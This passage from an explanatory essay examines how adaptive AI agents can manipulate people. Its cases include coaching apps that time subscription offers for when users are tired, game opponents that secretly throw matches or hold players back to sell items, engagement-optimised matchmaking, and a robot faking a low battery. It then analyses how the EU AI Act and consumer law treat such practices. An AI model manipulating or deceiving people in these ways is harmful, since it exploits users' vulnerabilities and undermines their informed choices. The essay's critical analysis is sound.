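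In rehabilitation, it is especially important to decide whether the agent should help with a task or teach the patient to do it alone. For example, a robot might support a patient's arm while she practises lifting a cup. If it is rewarded for each successful lift, it will do best to carry most of the weight. If it is rewarded for the lifts she can manage alone a week later, it may carry less, and she will spill more water today. The second objective is closer to a teacher's and is right for a patient who hopes to recover, but it would be cruel to someone with a permanent disability who just wants a drink. She may need the robot for the rest of her life, which would not be a sign that it had failed her.

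### Robots that promote kindness

A household robot could also steer its owner towards being kinder to others. It might remind her that her neighbour has just come out of hospital, or put a charity envelope on top of the takeaway menu. This isn't paternalism, because the aim is to benefit someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about pictures of starving infants used to encourage donations to Oxfam.

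The robot's steering becomes *moral paternalism* if the designer aims to improve the owner's character because a kinder person has a better life, and the robot interferes with her autonomy without her consent. If the designer aims only to help the neighbour, they can't defend the robot by saying that it makes the owner better off as judged by herself, since she may lose an evening and enjoy none of it.

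The designer needs some other justification, and the benefit to the neighbour provides one only up to a point. Mill thought the law could force a man to carry out his legal duties to others, such as supporting his children. Visiting a neighbour isn't a duty of that kind, so Mill's principles seem to limit the robot to advice and persuasion. A plain reminder is easy to defend, but a robot that sighed whenever its owner stayed in would be using guilt to pressure her, even though it had no feelings for her to hurt.

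People also disagree about which causes deserve their kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum (2015) in which people on the political left mostly supported nudges when the example had a liberal aim and opposed them when it had a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse. An owner who is happy for her robot to collect donations for a refugee charity might call it manipulative if it collected for a party she votes against. It would be safer to let her choose the causes. The robot would then mostly help her to be kind in ways she already approves of. This aim is modest but still useful, because many people forget kind gestures such as marking a friend's birthday.

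### Nudges tuned to one person

Unlike a cafeteria that arranges its food to encourage healthy choices, a coaching agent can change its timing, wording and suggestions for each user, watch how she responds, and adjust them again. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this *hypernudging*. *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* (Simion, 2025) describes health apps that recommend diets or treatments based on behavioural profiles instead of reasons a user could follow. The advice looks neutral even though the app has already given some options more weight than others.

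Sunstein's defence of nudges relies on people being free to refuse. That freedom protects someone less against an agent that can keep asking. Suppose an AI coach repeatedly asks a user to sign up for a year's premium plan, and she has a 10 percent chance of agreeing each time. If her answers are independent, the chance that she agrees at least once in ten requests is about 65 percent. If the coach learns to ask at moments when she agrees half the time, that chance is 75 percent after only two requests. She is still free to refuse, but she has to refuse every time because a single yes signs her up. The coach also learns from her refusals which approaches to drop.

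This matters most when agreeing once commits her for a long time. If the coach only suggests a walk, agreeing takes half an hour, and she can refuse tomorrow.

Simion goes further and claims that hypernudges are so hard to detect that people are unlikely to contest them. This seems overstated, since people often ignore reminders and delete apps. But a user who gets a suggestion at nine in the evening can't know that the agent tried six other times of day first.

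Tuning an agent to the individual also has benefits. A reminder to exercise at seven in the morning is useless to a nurse who works nights, and an agent that learns this will serve her better than one that treats everybody alike. Tuning also partly solves the problem of guessing what people want. But the data that shows when exercise suits her can also show when she is too tired to argue with the agent.

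The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a test that separates these two uses. A nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. The nurse would probably be pleased to learn that her coach writes at four in the afternoon because that is when she gets up, but she would be much less pleased to learn that it waits until the end of a double shift to offer her the premium plan.

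A developer can partly protect users by rewarding the agent for how often they meet goals they set themselves, rather than how often they agree to its requests. The developer can also limit how many times the agent may repeat a request. For example, if a user turns down a premium plan, the developer could require a coaching agent to wait six months before mentioning it again.

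## Game opponents that adjust to the player

In *dynamic difficulty adjustment*, as developers call it, software makes a game easier or harder, during play or between matches, depending on how the player is doing. For example, an opponent may play slightly worse after the player has lost twice. This change is much harder to notice than a sales pitch from a coaching app that keeps offering its premium plan.

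*Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) gives the usual argument for adjusting difficulty during play, which is that games are most entertaining when their difficulty matches the player's skill. No single setting can do that for everybody, so the software runs a loop that keeps adjusting the difficulty.

1. It records how the player is doing, for example how often she dies or how long a level takes her.
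2. It compares this with what the designers expected, or predicts what she will do next.
3. It changes something in the game.
4. It records what she does after the change, and starts again.

Games that adjust to the player differ mainly in what they change. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises a method that the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) patented in 2019 for altering a level by changing its seed value, a number that determines how the level turns out. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting* describes a small fighting game that weights enemy tactics and updates the weights during play. When people play each other, the software can choose a different opponent, which is called *matchmaking*, but it can't make an opponent weaker.

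### What the opponent is rewarded for

Suppose someone playing table tennis on a screen against a computer opponent can't return serves to her backhand. The same loop will respond to this weakness differently depending on the opponent's objective.

| If the developer rewards the opponent for | It will probably |
|---|---|
| her results a month later against an opponent that doesn't adjust | serve to her backhand, slowly at first and then faster |
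| how much she says she enjoyed the match | mix in a few backhand serves that she can just about return |
| how long she plays | avoid her backhand once she has lost twice |
| how much she spends | keep serving there while the game's shop sells a bat that helps |

All four opponents could let her win about half her matches, so she can't tell them apart by her results. Enjoyment and playing time often go together, but she may also keep playing at midnight because she refuses to stop on a loss. The incentive to sell her a way past the difficulty is strongest in free-to-play games. Netzer and Runge point out that the paid version of such a game often lets people progress faster, and difficulty controls how fast they progress without paying.

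### Pairing players so that fewer of them quit

In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned the common assumption that players are happiest in even matches. In one EA game, the chance that a player would stop playing for a week varied a good deal with their last three results.

| Last three results, in order | Stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| win, win, win | 3.7% |
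| win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Their method, *engagement-optimised matchmaking*, uses two players' skill ratings to predict how likely each result of a match is. It also predicts how likely each player is to quit after that result, based on her recent history. For players i and j, the combined risk is

Σₒ P(o) × [cᵢ(o) + cⱼ(o)]

where P(o) is the probability of result o, and cᵢ(o) and cⱼ(o) are the two players' chances of quitting after it. The software then pairs up everyone who is waiting so that the total risk is as low as possible.

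This example has four imaginary players. Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two matches. Cleo and Dan are weaker players who have each won their last two. The quitting risks come from the table, with 2.7 percent for the first row. Suppose there are no draws, equal players each win half the time, and a strong player beats a weaker one nine times in ten.

- **Even matches.** When Ana plays Ben, one of them wins (2.7) and the other loses for the third time (5.1), for a combined risk of 7.8. For Cleo and Dan it is 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6. The total is 16.4.
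- **Uneven matches.** When Ana plays Cleo, the combined risk is 0.9 × (2.7 + 4.9) + 0.1 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.72. Ben and Dan have the same risk, so the total is 15.44.

The software therefore chooses the uneven matches, which keep about one more player from quitting for every hundred such groups of four. But Cleo's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 10, and her risk of quitting rises from 4.3 percent to about 4.8, while Ana's falls from 3.9 to 2.9. As with the team scores for cars, the total doesn't show who is worse off. Cleo may get an easy match after a few defeats, but only if a weaker player is waiting.

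Chen and colleagues also find that, if only the next result matters, even matches are best when two players who draw have a lower combined risk of quitting than a winner and a loser. If their combined risk is higher, even matches are the worst possible policy.

They tested the method on 36.9 million one-against-one matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They now counted a player as having quit if she didn't start another such match within eight hours. They then simulated 10,000 rounds of matchmaking for each of five pool sizes. The table shows the average number of players who kept playing after one match.

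| Players waiting | Paired by skill | Paired at random | Paired to minimise quitting | Gain over pairing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.81 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 103.97 | 104.24 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 156.09 | 157.50 | 0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 207.09 | 209.37 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 259.65 | 261.19 | 0.8% |

(For the two largest pools, the paper's text gives gains of 1.1 and 0.6 percent, which match the gains over random pairing.)

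These gains are small and depend on the model being right, because the simulation used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit. Real players might behave differently. Chen and colleagues calculate that an advantage of 0.7 percent a round would grow to 15 percent for people who play 20 rounds. But in the simulation only about half the players continue after each match, so only about two in a million would play the 20 rounds needed to reach 15 percent.

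The simulation also keeps every player's skill fixed, so a match that would teach Cleo something has no advantage over one that wouldn't. Chen and colleagues note that a company could replace the objective with playing time or spending, and they suggest using the method for one-to-one tutoring online. A tutoring service that adopted it would give each pupil the tutor most likely to bring her back, even if that tutor did her homework for her.

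### Difficulty that keeps people playing

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and colleagues, also at EA, applied the same idea to games with levels. They treat a player's progress as a network of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next. Difficulty affects these probabilities, and the system sets it to keep the player in the game as long as possible. They report using the system in several EA games, where it increased engagement by up to 9 percent and had a neutral effect on revenue.

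An objective like this can work against the player's progress. As an invented example, suppose a player on the last level has a 10 percent chance of giving up after each failed attempt. If she has a 50 percent chance of passing each time, she will make 1.8 attempts on average before she passes or gives up. If the software cuts her chance of passing to 10 percent, she will make 5.3. Earlier in the game, letting her through would serve the objective better, since most of the levels are still ahead of her. Real players would probably get more frustrated with each failure, which would limit how long holding them back could serve the objective.

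### Matching players to sell them things

In October 2017, the publisher Activision received a patent for a system that, according to its abstract, "drives microtransactions in multiplayer video games", or small purchases inside a game. The system might match a junior player with an expert so that the junior player would want to buy the items the expert uses, according to the abstract as quoted in PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy*. In *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017), Activision said that a research team had filed the patent independently of its game studios and that no game used it.

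Activision has since described in unusual detail how it matches players in the shooting game *Call of Duty*. On the Call of Duty blog (2024), it denied that playing time or spending affects whom someone plays against. It said connection quality matters most, followed by waiting time, with skill among several other factors. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes a test that gave skill less weight than usual for half the players in North America. Fewer of those players came back within two weeks in nine of the ten skill groups, while more came back in the most skilled group.

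Activision can't measure fun directly, so it looks at how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, how matches turn out and how players answer surveys. Playing time can therefore influence which matchmaking system everyone gets, even if it has no effect on any individual's matches. The company doesn't seem to put reducing quitting above everything else, though. When it matched players more closely by skill, 90 percent of them quit less often, but it rejected the change because the best players had a worse time.

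Some players manipulate matchmaking too, by losing on purpose to get weaker opponents. Activision calls this "reverse boosting" and, to counter it, looks for measures of skill that people can't lower by killing their own characters.

Activision deliberately doesn't disclose when it runs tests, because knowing might affect how players respond. It also argued in 2024 that letting players opt out of its matchmaking would split them into smaller groups and make them wait longer. It has since softened its position. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) reports that the game labels its lists of matches as "Open", where skill hardly counts, or "Standard", where it counts more. With these labels, players know what kind of influence to expect and can choose between them.

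The company still thinks most players are better off when matchmaking considers skill. In July 2026 it introduced a new system in *Black Ops 7*. PCGamesN's *Modern Warfare 4 reopens the skill-based matchmaking can of worms* reports the developer's claims that more than half of players now quit 41 percent less often, and that open matchmaking had led to 59.2 percent more "not fun" ratings among 80 percent of players. These are the company's own figures, and other things may have changed between seasons. Still, the ratings are better evidence of enjoyment than playing time, because they come from asking players.

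### The lawsuit over football games

In November 2020, three players sued EA over the 2017 to 2021 editions of its sports games *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL* (*Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc*, 2020). In the Ultimate Team mode of these games, people build teams from packs of player cards, which they can buy. The plaintiffs claimed that EA secretly made good teams underperform so that people would think their teams were worse than they were and buy more packs.

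PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* reports that EA said it owned a patent on difficulty adjustment but had never used it in these games. The plaintiffs withdrew the case in February 2021, after EA gave them technical information and let them speak to its engineers. No court ruled on the claim, but the withdrawal is fairly good evidence against it, since the plaintiffs would have had good reason to continue if the engineers' answers had supported them.

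| | On record | Unproven |
|---|---|---|
| EA: pairing players to reduce quitting | a method and simulated results | that any live game uses it |
| EA: adjusting difficulty | use in several games, and patents | use in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL*, which EA denies |
| Activision: pairing players to sell items | a patent | use in any game, which Activision denies |
| Activision: pairing players by skill | use since at least 2007, and undisclosed tests | that spending or playing time affects someone's matches, which Activision denies |

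Players will probably keep suspecting more than this, partly because fair matches don't feel fair. Activision points out that about 3 percent of people who play five perfectly even matches will lose all five. Those players can't tell from their own results whether anyone arranged the losses.

### Does agreeing to play cover this?

A poker player who loses to a bluff can't fairly complain, and neither can a defender who falls for a footballer's feint, because both agreed to play a game that allows such tricks. The poker player can also reason about whether her opponent is bluffing, which is part of the skill of the game.

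An opponent that secretly loses on purpose misleads the player about whether it is trying to win. This differs from bluffing, which misleads her about an opponent's cards while that opponent is still trying to win. She accepted tricks like bluffing on the assumption that her opponent was trying. If the developer has made the opponent's mistakes look natural, she also can't learn to detect that it is losing on purpose.

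Still, many people play to relax and would happily accept an opponent that eases off. The developer could ask them through a setting that reads "Opponents in this mode may play worse after you lose", without revealing when they do so. Even without a notice, easing off hardly matters in an adventure game, where players don't expect a dragon to fight as well as it can. It matters much more when a result affects someone's ranking or leads her to spend money. If the claim about *FIFA* had been true, players would not have consented to the adjustment just by agreeing to play football.

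Matchmaking is a harder case because nobody loses on purpose. Ana and Cleo both try to win, and the software only decides that they should meet. A tennis tournament also decides who meets whom, but it publishes its rules. If the organisers secretly gave the hardest draws to people who would probably enter again anyway, the players would object, even though every match was genuine. Cleo agreed to the risk of meeting someone better, but not to being matched with Ana on the grounds that the software rated Cleo's defeat as less costly to the company.

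### Learning from an opponent that lets you win

A player who wins more often will think she is improving, which is reasonable if her opponents stay the same. But if the software adjusts her opponents so that she wins half her matches, her results will look the same whether she gets better or worse. If it gradually weakens them until she wins 60 percent, she may stop practising, or enter a club tournament and lose every match.

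The player can also learn bad moves. Suppose a chess beginner keeps bringing her queen out early. A good opponent would attack the queen and develop its own pieces while she moved it to safety. An opponent that needs to lose may ignore the chance, so she learns that the early attack works. This opponent hides her mistake, unlike the robot arm that exaggerated its lag and so gave its partner more to correct.

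However, a beginner who loses every game may give up and stop learning. In a later post on the Call of Duty blog, Activision accepts that better opponents may help people improve over time, but reports that players who were badly outplayed tended to quit. The post gives no figures on whether those who stayed got better. A developer could test whether easing off helps beginners learn by randomly assigning them to an opponent that eases off or one that plays at a fixed level. A month later, everyone, including those who had stopped playing, would play the same unadjusted opponent.

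An opponent can also make a game easier without hiding it. In Go, the weaker player traditionally starts with extra stones on the board and gets fewer as she improves. She knows how much help she is getting, so she can tell she has improved when she needs one stone fewer.

Chess programs can offer something similar by playing at a stated strength. The simplest way to weaken a strong program is to mix in random blunders, but then a beginner may learn to wait for mistakes that no person would make. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, instead trained a program called Maia on games between people of a given rating, to predict the moves players at that level make. Its mistakes are closer to those she will meet in a club, so learning to punish them is useful.

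Go also provides evidence that people can learn from programs that make no concessions. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and more often made moves that nobody had played before. The study used a program to rate the moves, so some of the improvement may reflect players adopting its style. Professionals can also study a program's moves at leisure and work out why they are good, whereas a beginner who simply kept losing to it would probably learn much less.

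## The EU ban on manipulative AI

In the European Union, a game opponent that holds players back to make them spend money might be illegal. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban applies to companies that supply these systems and to companies that use them. But it covers much less than most philosophers would call manipulation, because a system is banned only if it meets all of several conditions.

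### What the ban requires

Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may supply or use an AI system that

1. deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques",
2. with the objective or the effect of materially distorting how people behave, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
3. so that they take a decision they would otherwise not have taken,
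4. in a way that causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each part of the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the Act's bans narrowly, since breaking them carries the highest fines under the Act.

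The Commission counts a technique as *subliminal* if it can influence someone while she is unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effect on her decisions or opinions. This covers more than images that flash by too fast to see. On that reading, the rehabilitation display that understates a patient's force is probably subliminal, even though she can see the display.

*Purposefully manipulative* techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit a bias or a weakness. The ban covers them even when someone notices the influence but can't resist it. *Deceptive* techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot that makes up a fact by accident may fall outside the ban if its developer warned users about such errors, took precautions and didn't intend it for sensitive uses such as health.

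The second condition is that the technique substantially reduces someone's ability to decide, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, where the test is how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. If a system tailors its influence to one person, an authority can consider the effect on that person instead. This would often be necessary for an agent that models how its partner learns.

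The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect the person's own behaviour. Hardly anyone working with an agent that secretly steers them meets the last condition. True statements can also impair a decision. The Court of Justice has held, under consumer law, that accurate information may be misleading because of how a company presents it.

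### When harm is significant

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission suggests judging its significance by how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually aren't significant enough, while lasting or irreversible harm typically is. Reversibility therefore matters under the law, but only as a measure of how bad the harm is.

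The Commission notes that psychological harm can build up before anyone notices it, giving the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. Many small actions can therefore add up to significant harm to one person. But the effect on each individual has to be significant, which seems to rule out adding together trivial losses to thousands of people.

An authority can act before the harm happens. It can consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it.

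### Children, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But it doesn't require any particular technique. An authority also doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since the people this ban protects may already be less able to make one.

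The Commission's examples are a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and a game that uses AI to personalise unpredictable rewards so that children play compulsively. Heavy debt can count as an economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone may experience it, so an agent that exploits an adult's loneliness would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

### Persuasion, training and therapy

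Neither ban covers lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuaders as open about what they are doing. They give people accurate information and let them evaluate it, which tends to benefit both sides. Manipulators, in its description, mostly work covertly and often gain at the other person's expense. This distinction comes close to combining three of the criteria for teaching: reasons, interests and disclosure.

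Consent can also make a difference. In the Commission's view, a language app that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and its users freely agree. Therapists may use such techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if they follow the law and medical standards, including the need for explicit consent. A clinic could rely on this to use the distorted force display, but only if it told patients first.

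The Commission is more lenient about training. It accepts security exercises that send people fake phishing messages without telling them, because the manipulation is temporary, teaches them something useful and does no significant harm.

More surprisingly, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It reasons that the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, and it does not mention consent in this example. Article 5 therefore offers little protection to someone who objects to being manipulated for her own good.

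### Applying the ban to four agents

The verdicts in this table are analysis, not settled law. All four agents are interacting with adults.

| | Banned technique? | Impaired decision? | Significant harm? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car edges in front of a driver | probably not | no | only if there is a crash | her decision is informed enough |
| Robot arm exaggerates its lag | yes, unless she knows | arguably | unlikely | harm |
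| Health coach offers a premium plan when she is tired | probably | arguably | unlikely at ordinary prices | harm |
| Game opponent holds her back to sell her a bat | probably | arguably | only if she spends a lot | harm |

The driver brakes because she can see a car in front of her, which is a good reason to brake. Even if she crashed, Article 5(1)(a) probably wouldn't apply, though traffic law and product safety law might. A car that signalled a turn it wasn't going to make would come closer to the ban, because it would be deceiving her and a crash would be foreseeable. A fleet that secretly learned which commuters give way would also come closer, but losing 50 minutes a year is hardly significant harm.

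The arm gives its operator misleading information so that she will move differently. This resembles the phishing exercise, and the worst likely result is that she overcorrects for a while. But if a similar arm trained surgeons and stopped exaggerating too late, a surgeon might injure a patient, and the ban also covers harm to other people. The case would depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the injury and what precautions it took.

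A coach that suggests walks to a woman who asked for help with walking is using lawful persuasion. Waiting until the end of her double shift to offer her the premium plan is probably not lawful persuasion. The Commission considers it manipulation when a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which is a similar practice. But the ban also requires significant harm, and few people would suffer that from a year's subscription. Bad health advice is more dangerous. The Commission thinks a well-being chatbot would break the ban if it exploited users' vulnerabilities to push them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and this could foreseeably cause a heart attack. The ban would apply even if the developer never intended the chatbot to do this, unless the developer had taken suitable precautions.

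Whether the game opponent causes significant harm depends largely on how often the player pays. If she buys a €5 item twice a week, she spends €520 a year, which would be a serious loss for some people but only a nuisance for others. If the player is a child, an authority could use Article 5(1)(b), and the company couldn't argue in its defence that she understood what she was buying. The authority would still have to show significant harm to her finances or to her sleep, schoolwork and health.

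### Manipulation that does little harm

Three of the four cases depend on harm, so Article 5 is unlikely to apply to a company that manipulates people only slightly, or to a warehouse robot that fakes a low battery to make a worker carry its boxes for an afternoon. Anyone who thinks such tricks are wrong even when they do no harm will find the law too weak.

One reply is that a fine meant for the worst practices would be disproportionate for a trick like this, and that other laws cover lesser wrongs. The Commission points out that EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. But consumer law protects people as customers, and neither the warehouse worker nor the driver behind a robotaxi is the robot company's customer.

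Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up slowly, but doubts that it will prevent the damage from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood for months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Commission's example of a companion app is similar, so the main obstacle is proof rather than the Act's wording. An authority would have to show that the chatbot made the person worse, when they may also have lost their job or their partner that year. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the chatbot could provide such evidence, but only the company can easily do that.

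### Undefined terms and changed preferences

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised the draft that the European Parliament had adopted that June for leaving its main terms undefined. Some of its criticisms no longer apply. For example, the draft protected people's "personality traits" without explaining what these were, but the final bans on manipulation don't mention them. The paper also recommended a broad definition of subliminal techniques, and the Commission's guidelines contain a very similar one. The Act itself doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique, however, so the Commission's definitions are only guidance.

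Some of the proposed definitions also have problems. Franklin and colleagues say that a decision is informed only if, among other things, it is free of manipulation. This definition is circular if we test whether a system is manipulative by checking whether people's decisions are informed.

Franklin and colleagues' more important objection is that the Act covers behaviour but overlooks preferences. A system could change what someone wants long before her behaviour changes. For example, an app might make a teenager more anxious about her looks over the course of a year, and at twenty she might pay for a risky operation as a result. She may make no decision during that year that an authority could point to. They therefore wanted the Act to forbid AI systems from purposefully and materially manipulating or distorting people's preferences.

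The Commission's interpretation partly addresses this. It includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and it counts any reasonably likely harm, however late it appears. But those effects still have to lead to a harmful decision. An agent that gave its partner a new taste by a method she would have objected to, but left her content, would not violate the ban.

A ban on distorting people's preferences would cover that agent, but an authority would need a way to tell a distorted preference from one that has merely changed. The preferences of the woman who came to prefer Bach to film songs changed too, and none of the standards for judging such changes is always right. Requiring harm at least gives the authority something to measure besides the preference itself.

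### Finding a purpose in a trained system

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" is hard to apply to an agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error. The Commission does not require that a human intended the manipulation. It accepts that a system can learn to manipulate because people's ratings reward it, and can have implicit objectives of its own. But it exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer took suitable precautions. In one sense, all manipulation that a system learns in training is incidental, because no one intended it.

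Franklin and colleagues borrow a more precise test from earlier research. A system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. A planner with a model of its partner can pass this test. A game opponent might not, because it can learn by trial and error to serve to a player's backhand without predicting that this will lead her to buy a bat, even though the serves she faces are the same as if it had predicted the purchase.

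A better test is to remove the operator's gain, as in the test for cars. Retraining the opponent without its reward for sales would show whether that reward explains how it serves, even if nothing inside the system counts as a prediction.

In 2026 the EU took another approach when it added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer can break these bans even if the system has a different purpose. This happens if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical changes. Under a similar rule for manipulation, an authority would not have to look for a purpose. The rule would be harder to enforce than the image bans, because someone can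 recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but it may take months of data to show that an agent is manipulating people.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

A company that breaks the bans in Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

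The bans seem to have had little visible effect so far. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, which isn't a strong source, reports no formal enforcement against any banned practice by April 2026, and no manipulation case appears to have become public since. Authorities may also prefer laws they have used before. In January 2026, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to open an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool.

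Enforcement of the AI Act expanded on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since then, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated, and deepfakes have needed a label. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. A coaching app must make clear that its user is talking to an AI system, but she learns less from this than she would from even a minimal notice that the system adapts to her. Krook also cites growing evidence that such labels can increase people's trust in a system.

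The amendments that added the two bans on sexual images came into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans applied from 2 December. The same law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights organisation EDRi complained that the EU had added new prohibitions "in a very rushed way" while weakening other parts of the Act.

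### What consumer law adds for games

For game companies, consumer law may matter more than Article 5. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a buying decision she otherwise wouldn't have made. An authority doesn't have to show significant harm. If a company secretly made an opponent harder to beat to sell a €5 bat, an authority could plausibly argue that hiding the change misled players.

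On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would keep most of the old rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal. One would bar companies from offering minors "pay-to-progress" purchases, which help a player advance. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* reports that the proposal refers to artificial difficulty barriers and progress so slow that playing for free isn't a real option. That describes the opponent with the bat almost exactly. Breaking the rule would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the practice had distorted anyone's decision.

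Adults would get less protection. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), companies would have to let adults switch off four kinds of feature: content that plays without a break, notifications unrelated to what they have been doing, rewards for using a service at set times or more often, and simulated personal relationships. An opponent that avoids a player's backhand to keep her playing doesn't clearly fit any of these, nor does matchmaking that aims to stop people quitting.

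Some critics think an off switch is too weak even for the features it covers. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objected that hiding the switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. The research on defaults supports her objection. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them.

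Games companies think the proposal goes too far. In PocketGamer.biz's *Finnish and German games associations warn EU Digital Fairness Act could hurt*, the German association puts in-game purchases in Germany at €4.1 billion in 2025, compared with €800 million from traditional game sales. The Finnish association complains that the definitions of pay-to-win and pay-to-progress are vague.

Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and it isn't expected to be in force before the end of 2028, according to Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That leaves time to deal with the Finnish complaint, which has some merit. Many players enjoy a hard level, and difficulty alone doesn't show that a company is trying to sell them a way past it. A company could answer that suspicion by showing that the level is just as hard in a version of the game with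 no shop.
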